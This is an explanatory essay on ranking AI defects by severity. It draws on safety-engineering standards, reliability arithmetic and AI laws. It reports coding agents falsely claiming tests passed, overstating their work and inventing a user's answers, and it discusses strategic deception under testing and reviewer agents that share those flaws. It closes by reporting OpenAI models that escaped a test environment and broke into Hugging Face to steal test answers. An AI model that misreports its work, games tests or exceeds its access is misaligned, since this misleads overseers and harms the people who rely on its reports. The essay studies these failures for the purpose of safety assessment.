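# Telling Tolerable Defects from Catastrophic Ones in AI Systems

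## Defects, severity and shared causes

Every computer system of any size has defects, and its designers have to decide which they can tolerate and which must never lead to harm. Safety engineers have faced that decision for decades in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. They rank possible failures by how much damage each would do, and they add backups so that one broken part does not bring down the whole system. Both practices carry over to artificial intelligence (AI), but backups do so less reliably. A backup helps only if it still works when the main system fails, and backup software has often failed together with the software it backs up. Some defects in AI also affect what a system pursues, and it is unclear whether those behave like ordinary bugs, which are local and repairable, or like a fault that every copy and every safeguard shares.

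### Defect, failure and harm

Suppose a programmer writes a routine that counts days and forgets that some years have a 29 February. The omission is a *defect* (or flaw), which is a property of a system's design, code or training that can make it fail. It has no effect until the next leap year, when the routine returns a wrong date. That is a *failure*, meaning an occasion when the system does not do what it should. Whether anyone suffers *harm* depends on what the date is used for. A birthday card would arrive a day late, but a chemotherapy patient may get a dose on the wrong day.

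*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) breaks the path from defect to failure into steps. A defect, which the paper calls a fault, lies dormant until some input or condition activates it. It then produces an error, a wrong value inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it reaches the service the user receives. Many errors never do, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. The number of defects is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures, and a worse one to the amount of harm.

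A system's *specification*, the statement of what it is supposed to do, can also be wrong. If the hospital's written requirements gave every February 28 days, a program could follow them exactly and still let patients down. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge a system by its intended function rather than by the document describing it. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one.

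### Why severity depends on the setting

*Severity* is how bad the consequences of a failure are. Engineers rate it separately from how likely the failure is, since one can be high while the other is low. A spell-checker that underlines an unusual surname fails many times a day, but each failure only annoys the user for a second. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may go unused for thirty years, and a single failure when operators need it could be a disaster.

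Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of the severity scale by comparing a failure's harm with the benefit of correct service. The harm is about equal to the benefit in a minor failure, and orders of magnitude greater, or too great to compare meaningfully, in a catastrophic one. Engineering standards divide the range between into classes and set a maximum probability for each. In practice, a *catastrophic* failure is one so bad that it must not happen even once. A defect is *tolerable* if the designers accept it because the harm is bounded and someone can notice and repair it in time. A defect that does little damage each time is therefore not tolerable if nobody is in a position to notice it.

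The same leap-year routine was harmless in the greeting-card program and dangerous in the hospital, so a defect's severity depends partly on what the system controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this to AI in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. If a system has a specific purpose, engineers can list the harms it could do, quantify them and work back to how dependable the system has to be. They can't make such a list for a general-purpose model that people use for any office task.

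The number of copies of a system also matters. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that all use the same image-recognition algorithm, where one flaw could make any of the cars crash. If the triggering condition appears in many places on the same morning, the crashes happen before anybody can recall the fleet. Severity also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, but nobody can take back a dose of medicine. Arnold and Toner also point out that AI systems often act within microseconds, too fast for an operator to intervene.

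### Random failures and systematic faults

The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, separates two origins of failure in control equipment. Some parts fail from wear and tear, at unpredictable times. Others fail because of an error in the specification or design, which a particular combination of inputs or surroundings brings out. The international standard IEC 61508 makes a similar division. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the standard as saying that a systematic failure is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it. Morgan, writing to a mailing list on system safety, found the standard's definition of random failure incomplete because it refers to hardware degrading, yet a few stray photons can flip a bit in a memory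 chip. Under a broader definition, a *random failure* comes from wear or chance and strikes identical parts at different times, while a *systematic fault* lies in the design or specification and makes every identical copy fail whenever the triggering conditions arise.

*Redundancy* means having more than one part able to do a job, so that one can fail without harm. It works very well against random failures. If a hospital has two identical pumps, each out of order on one day in a hundred, and their bearings wear out at different times, both pumps will be out together on roughly one day in ten thousand. But if the hospital has two computers running the faulty leap-year routine, both will be wrong on 29 February. Ten computers would all be wrong too, and comparing their answers would raise no alarm because they would all agree.

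Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which two or more supposedly redundant parts fail on the same occasion because of a shared cause. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, calls the wider class "common-cause" failures and reserves "common-mode" for cases where the parts also fail in the same way, but the distinction hardly matters for copies of one program. Hardware has common-mode failures too, but Wyman and Johnson observed in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that in reactor protection systems these were often spread out over time, which gave the plants a way to cope. They warned that identical software in identical backup systems could fail everywhere at once.

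The obvious remedy is to make the backups different. Avižienis and colleagues recommend separate designs against design faults that recur reliably under the same conditions. They note that going back a step and trying again is often enough for faults that depend on a rare and fleeting internal state. One way to get separate designs is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. It fails if enough versions go wrong on the same input, which is called a *coincident failure*. Sharp, Hadley and Ashmore (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes and found that the danger is widely recognised but that there is no preferred way to protect against it.

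### Multiplying safeguards

*Defence in depth* means layering several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. People often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are gaps in protection and harm gets through only if holes in every slice line up.

The arithmetic behind the picture is short. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in a hundred uses. If one safeguard's failure makes another's no likelier, the chance that all three fail on the same use is

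0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. This is the product rule, and the condition on it is the *independence assumption*. Now suppose instead that the three always fail together. Then the second and third stop nothing that the first lets through, and the chance of harm is 0.01, one in a hundred. Over a million uses, the first case leads to one harmful event on average and the second to ten thousand. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would cut the first risk a hundredfold. If it too always failed along with the others, it would leave the second risk where it was.

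Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between these extremes, and formulas exist for the intermediate cases. In practice, though, testing each safeguard separately cannot show where in that range a system lies. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred when tested separately, the results fit both extremes equally well. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* therefore requires whoever claims the protection to demonstrate that a layer has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer in the claim before counting it as independent.

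### Language models and alignment flaws

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and programming assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Then they adjust them further by rewarding some outputs over others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common sources of reward: human raters who compare answers and mark the better one, and programs that score the result, for example by checking whether generated code passes its tests. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, developers can't explain misbehaviour by finding a faulty line.

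After training, the developer loads the same weights onto as many machines as customers need. Two people using one model have different conversations, but the same numbers produce both. A defect in the weights is therefore a systematic fault. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one copy may fail at a task where another succeeds, but all the copies share the same tendency to fail in certain situations.

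An *alignment flaw* is a defect that makes an AI system pursue something other than what its designers or users intend. Arnold and Toner describe nearly the same thing as "failures of specification". Their everyday example is a social media algorithm designed to recommend engaging content, which heavily recommends conspiracy theories and hate speech because they engage many users. An employee with the same instruction could have worked out that the company did not want this. The platforms have had to keep adding patches. *Strategic deception* is an alignment flaw that would make patching much harder. A system with this flaw behaves well when it believes it is being tested, in order to behave otherwise later, so passing a test no longer shows that the defect is absent.

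### A coding agent that reports checks it never ran

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files, running commands and reading the results. When it finishes, it writes the programmer a report. Suppose such an agent sometimes reports that a check passed when it never ran the check. Whether its designers can tolerate this defect depends on how bad it can get and whether the agent's copies and checkers share it.

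Real agents do this, though how often depends heavily on what one counts. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Invented checks probably make up a small share of these claims. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved and 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check. For instance, one agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real services, got a pass in 19 milliseconds and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung immediately. The agent had run a check, but not one that could support what it told the user.

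In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave fourteen agent set-ups six small tasks, three times each, and compared every final message with the agent's command log. He counted three faults together: claiming that tests pass without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Most set-ups had none of these faults. Google's Gemini CLI had a fault in five of its eighteen runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code in two.

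*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, grades a false "tests pass" as less severe when it concerns a typo fix in a documentation file than when it concerns a change to login security that then goes live. The lab found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. But it called a case severe if the consequences were serious or if the conduct was flagrant, and only serious consequences count as severity in the engineering sense. In one of its severe examples, an agent made up a user's answers to sixteen questions and saved them as the user's decisions. The damage was a document on a side branch, which was not kept after the user objected.

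Tang and colleagues recorded consequences separately from the type of defect. They collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. In 22.58% of them, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. Across all the episodes, 90.50% led only to lost effort or trust, 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07% (eleven episodes) caused damage that was hard to reverse. The setting also seems to matter. When agents did damage, it reached external systems in 7.82% of cases in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, and in 1.60% of cases in code-editor sessions, though the agents and tasks also differed between the two.

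These numbers are only partly reassuring, because they cover failures that a developer noticed, and a false report of success makes failures harder to notice. Of the fixes visible in the logs, 91.49% came only after the developer objected. The harm stayed small largely because someone was reading the output. A false report is a tolerable defect when a watchful programmer is building a hobby website, but it could kill people if the software controls an insulin pump and nobody reruns the checks.

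Tang and colleagues suggest that the defect may arise because current rewards favour working code and answers that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. If so, the habit is in the weights, which every copy shares. Even so, copies need not all fail at the same time. In Parikh's experiment, Gemini CLI must have behaved differently across repeats of at least one task, because five is not a multiple of three. The surrounding software also matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies inside Gemini CLI and in all six inside another program.

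The checkers may be the bigger worry, because the natural way to check one agent's work at scale is to have another agent review it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, they ended between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs with a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. Reviewers can evidently have the same kind of defect as the agents they review, but this does not establish that they fail on the same occasions, and whether the product rule holds depends on that. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking AI will often take more AI, and ask for checkers that differ from the system they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. False reports can also spread without any shared defect because, as Yang and colleagues point out,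 an agent that resumes a long task depends on the record from an earlier session.

Suppose the coding agent makes up a passing result once in a hundred tasks, and a reviewing agent misses a made-up result once in a hundred times. If these errors are independent, a false report gets through once in ten thousand tasks. If the reviewer runs on the same weights and skips the check on the same tasks as the first agent, false reports get through about once in a hundred tasks, so the reviewer adds almost no protection.

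## How engineering standards rank failures by consequence

A false report that gets past a reviewer once in ten thousand tasks could be trivial or intolerable, depending on what the report is about. Engineering standards provide a procedure for making that judgement. Engineers first decide how bad a failure would be, which determines how rare they have to make it or how much work they must put into preventing it.

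### The US military's four categories

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), engineers first list hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. They look for these in the hardware, software, intended use and surroundings. They then give each possible accident a severity category and a probability level, and use a matrix to convert the pair into a level of risk. The table shows three of the probability levels. Any one of the harms in a row is enough to put an accident in that severity category.

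| Category | Harm to people or the environment | Financial loss | Risk if frequent | Risk if remote | Risk if improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or irreversible significant environmental damage | $10 million or more | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or reversible significant environmental damage | $1 million to $10 million | High | Medium | Medium |
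| Marginal | Injury costing at least one day's work, or reversible moderate environmental damage | $100,000 to $1 million | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Injury costing no working time, or minimal environmental damage | Under $100,000 | Medium | Low | Low |

A single death makes an accident catastrophic, a far lower threshold than in recent AI laws. But the matrix allows some risk of catastrophe. An "Improbable" catastrophe, which generally means one with a chance below one in a million, gets the same Medium rating as a negligible injury that happens frequently. An official with enough authority may accept even a High risk if a representative of the users agrees.

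The Department of Defense is stricter about what counts as removing a hazard. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move an accident to the "eliminated" level, because the hazard is still there. Designers should first look for a design without the hazard, and should avoid relying on signs and training alone when the result could be catastrophic or critical.

Engineers can rarely estimate how often a program will fail, so for software the standard adds a second scale, which rates how much control the software has. This rating and the severity of a possible accident together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. A coding agent that deploys its own changes would therefore need more scrutiny than one whose changes a programmer has to approve, even if the worst possible accident were the same.

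### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a probability limit for each class of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the binding US rule for large aircraft. The accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), has five classes and gives the limits as approximate average probabilities per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability |
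|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

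The limit of one in a billion flight hours dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Because that total was impractical to check, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the total equally among them, which allowed each one to occur once in a billion hours. The limit therefore depends on a guess about how many ways a system can fail catastrophically. If a system had ten thousand, and each just met the limit, a catastrophe would occur about once in 100,000 hours.

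The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however low its calculated probability of failure, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. Designers can multiply the probabilities of several failures only if they show that the failures are independent. Otherwise, the agency treats them as one failure. Two computers running the same program count as one part unless the manufacturer can show that they fail independently. By the same reasoning, a coding agent and a reviewing agent with the same weights would count as one safeguard.

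The guidance also covers failures that nobody notices. If a failure would be catastrophic only when the crew does not know about it, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Losing the warning is itself classed as a major failure unless the manufacturer can justify another class. A coding agent's report that the tests passed is like an unlit warning light, since both indicate that no fault was found. An invented pass in a safety-critical system would therefore be classed as a major failure by default, however small the mistake in the code.

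Engineers classify a failure by using their judgement to predict its consequences, and they can get it wrong, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's flight software.

### Software levels without failure rates

Engineers can use records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will break, but they have no comparable records for mistakes in a new program. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list every state such a system might enter. It lets manufacturers rely instead on a disciplined development process, which is stricter where a failure would be worse.

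Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the FAA recognises in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017), in the trade magazine Mobility Engineering, describes how the severity classes correspond to five levels, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. The level determines which objectives developers have to meet, such as tracing every requirement through to the code and the tests. Level A has 71 objectives and Level E has none, according to *What is DO-178C* by the software company Ansys.

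Thirty of the Level A objectives require "independence", which means that someone other than the person who produced the work must check it. This is weaker than the statistical independence needed for the product rule, because two people can misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

The standard attaches no failure rate to any level, so reaching Level A does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. More careful work plausibly leaves fewer defects, but completing the standard's objectives does not measure how many remain. The standard also leaves much of the reasoning behind its objectives unstated. NASA's Langley Research Center later reconstructed that reasoning in a report for the FAA.

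IEC 61508, the international standard that separates random from systematic failures, takes a similar approach for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants. It has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a system in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. Designers calculate the hardware's contribution from how often its parts fail at random. They don't do this for software, because the standard treats software faults as systematic. Instead, the standard recommends design and testing methods, more strongly at higher levels.

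### Failure mode and effects analysis

Before engineers can rate failures, they have to find them. One common method is failure mode and effects analysis, which works upwards from the parts. Suppose a team applies it to an insulin pump:

1. They write down what the pump has to do and list its parts, or its functions if there are too many parts.
2. For each item they list the *failure modes*, the specific ways it can fail. A motor might not start, might run slowly or might not stop.
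3. They trace the effect of each mode from the motor to the pump and then to the patient.
4. They record likely causes, and anything that would reveal the problem in time.
5. They decide which modes need a design change, make the changes and repeat the analysis.

Many companies use scores for the fifth step. The team rates severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A detection score of 10 means almost nothing would reveal the problem in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest-numbered failures first.

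This can put failures in a perverse order. Suppose the motor very occasionally fails to stop and delivers a lethal dose, although an alarm usually catches it. The team scores this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection:

10 × 2 × 3 = 60.

The pump's battery gauge, meanwhile, often reads slightly low, so patients recharge too early and rarely realise it. That gets 2 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 7 for detection:

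2 × 9 × 7 = 126.

The needless recharging comes out twice as urgent as the lethal dose.

Multiplying these scores is misleading because they are only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but that doesn't mean a death is five times as bad as an unnecessary recharge. Occurrence scores aren't proportional to frequency either. If 2 stands for once in 100,000 days of use and 9 for once in ten days, a million days would bring ten motor failures and 100,000 early recharges. Most people would still fix the motor before the gauge. Industry groups for American and German carmakers replaced multiplication in their joint 2019 handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight. Aviation avoids the problem by setting the allowed probability of a failure according to its severity class, so ease of detection can't offset the risk of death.

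Better scoring would not help with failures the team never lists. The FAA warns that engineers typically identify only the dominant failure modes of each component, and that they cannot feasibly analyse modern microcircuits part by part. The method also tends to consider failures one at a time, so the agency describes two others. In a fault tree, engineers start from the accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a common-mode analysis, they check whether failures they have treated as independent really are.

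### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed why engineers cannot measure the reliability of the most dangerous systems by running the software and counting failures. Software faults are systematic, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so failures are scattered over time and engineers can speak of a failure rate.

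Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). If a tester sees no failures in *n* hours, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand hours without failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below three in a thousand per hour. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate those hours. If someone changed the software in the meantime, the earlier hours would count for the new version only if someone could also argue that the change was harmless.

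Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Their example program at first failed on 98% of its inputs. After five rounds of fixes, it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand tests a minute.

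The other shortcut is N-version programming. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Testers can measure the first figure, but the second depends on independence, which they would have to test separately. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could watch for a hundred years and probably never see two versions fail together. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300. Experiments cannot establish independence precisely enough for the calculation, although they can show that versions are not independent.

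AI products have one advantage over aircraft in that they are used far more often. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would reach three billion in three days. But at that volume, a failure that happened once in a billion requests would happen about once a day, so the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures would have to be far lower. The developer would also be testing on the public, and would have to recognise every failure. The formula also assumes the failure rate is the same in testing and in use, which would not hold for a model capable of strategic deception.

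### When a system has no fixed purpose

These schemes all need a known purpose and a list of possible failures, and a general-purpose model comes with neither. A failure mode and effects analysis of the coding agent could list "reports a pass for a test it never ran" as a failure mode. It would also have to list the effect, which might be a broken hobby website or an overdose from an insulin pump, depending on the customer. Rating every mode by its worst imaginable use would make nearly all of them catastrophic, and the ranking would no longer help anyone decide what to fix. Averaging over users would obscure the severe effect on the insulin pump because most of the other uses, like hobby websites, are low-risk.

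Software standards are hard to apply to neural networks for a different reason. Under DO-178C, developers trace requirements to code and check that their tests have exercised the code. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single input can exercise nearly all of it. The weights contain what the network has learned, and no requirement corresponds to a particular weight.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should assure the system around the model. They regard aligning an opaque model as intractable, partly because training leaves "huge numbers of individually rare defects". They would treat the model as untrusted and have a separate component check its outputs while it runs. In an insulin pump, a few lines of conventional code could block any dose the model recommended above a limit. Engineers could then apply the old standards to those few lines, and many of the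 model's defects would become tolerable.

This works to the extent that someone can state what a safe output is. A simple program, without AI, could rerun the coding agent's tests and catch a fabricated claim that they passed. It could not tell whether the tests covered what the user cared about, and overstated results seem to be much more common than misreported checks. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents. If the checker also has to be a language model, the designers must again ask whether it fails in the same cases as the agent.

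The two also believe that existential threats from AI are remote, because they think current technology is far from real intelligence. The rapid progress of 2026 has made that view harder to maintain. But their case for external checks doesn't depend on it, and more capable models would make reliable checks more important.

Standards bodies have made more progress with machine-learned components than with general-purpose models. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to use AI in safety functions but sets no binding requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write a process for machine learning, and limited the first edition to models that finish learning before they enter service. In each case the component has a defined job, such as recognising a pedestrian or a runway, so engineers can still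 ask what happens if it fails.

The military standard has changed more slowly. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it or adopt a civilian one. In June 2026, the current version was still an amended edition E, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which has no specific guidance on machine learning.

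## Severity scales for AI in law and company practice

Legislators and AI companies drew their own lines between bad and catastrophic while standards bodies were still working out how to treat machine learning. These lines variously depend on how much harm a system has done, what a model can do, or how far a single act departed from what the user wanted, so the same flaw can look minor on one scale and alarming on another.

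### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. In AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

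- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers any death or injury, even to one person, that results from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results.

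That last provision comes closest to regulating a flaw rather than the damage it does. But it does not apply if the model deceived its developer in a test designed to provoke deception, which is where a developer would hope to find the flaw.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It also sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's $1 million. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

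Because the state laws set their threshold for a "single incident", they may not cover a flaw that many copies of a model share and that causes harm in separate places. Suppose a frontier model recommends a wrong drug dose, and over a year one patient dies in each of sixty hospitals. The US military standard would class each death as catastrophic. The state laws would probably treat the deaths as sixty separate incidents, each far below the threshold. Bad medical advice is also not among the three kinds of conduct the laws list, so even sixty deaths on one day might not qualify.

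### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act defines risk as engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act calls an event that must be reported to the authorities a *serious incident*. Under the definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

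A single death meets the Act's threshold, and the Act sets no figure for "serious harm". DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised the definition as too vague to plan around. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance to clarify it. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, serious harm to health under the draft includes any condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs a stay there, which is a much lower threshold than fifty casualties.

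Developers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also include a root cause analysis, which gives a regulator some chance of recognising that two small incidents came from the same flaw. California and New York require only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

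| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest category | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Serious incident |
| Harm to people | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Same | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Harm to property | More than $1 billion in one incident | Same | "Serious harm", with no figure |
| Time allowed for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
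| Root cause analysis in the report | No | No | Yes, under the Code of Practice |

### A proposal for international escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. *Causation.* Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, as they often exclude military uses?
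3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. *Harm.* What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. *Spread.* Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
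7. *Irreversibility.* Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided accident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor can mark an incident "escalate" or "alert", or discard it. An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", meaning that governments should coordinate, even if nobody has been harmed. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to "escalate". A near miss, or a cross-border incident with milder effects, leads to "alert", meaning that governments share information or offer support. The assessor discards all other incidents.

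Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents. It classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. One alert concerned an apparent alignment flaw. A coding agent had researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who rejected its code. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so nobody can tell how many other agents have the same defect.

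The exercise also exposed four gaps, most of which the current laws share:

- **Waiting for harm.** Most reporting duties begin only once somebody has suffered harm. A developer may see its model help with a weapon and never learn what happened next.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but the whole flood would rate 4 or 5.
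- **Thresholds that are hard to apply.** A developer cannot easily tell from its data whether a model has infringed a fundamental right. California's figures are clear, but they leave out a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.
- **Harm with no beginning.** Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that around 500,000 people a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. No single event marks the start of that harm.

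For the last of these, they suggest a practice from banking. Banks expect some fraud, set a tolerated level and raise the alarm when losses rise abnormally above it. To do the same for AI, developers would first have to agree on what to count, and then publish figures continuously.

The procedure was awkward to apply to the cumulative cases. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping related events pushed both the Grok images and the psychological harm over the severity threshold, although neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm on their quantified scale. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no rule for adding categories. The two escalations therefore seem to rest more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and that ten incidents is a small sample.

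Even so, the fourth criterion improves on the state laws. When an assessor groups incidents by root cause, the severity rating begins to describe the defect rather than one of its effects. EU rules already require financial firms to group computer failures this way. Grouping AI incidents is harder because related ones may involve different developers, who would have to share their data before anyone could see the pattern.

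### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that rates models by their dangerous capabilities. *High* is the lower of its two tiers and *Critical* the upper. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways for a model to reach Critical, either of which is enough:

- It can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, without human help.
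- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

Each tier brings obligations, which for High include tighter security, safeguards against misuse and protection against deceptive behaviour during heavy internal use (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI promised to stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

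OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident as an example of severe harm, so the legal threshold is now part of company policy. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still at an early stage. The top tier for cyberattacks matches the definition of Critical almost word for word. A model reaches the top tier for loss of control when it surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and nobody can rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

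A model could be rated Critical without ever misbehaving, because the rating measures the most damage a flaw could do, not whether the model has one. The military standard's rating of how much control a piece of software has is similar, since it also applies before anything goes wrong.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach crossed the line

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats as High for cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model.

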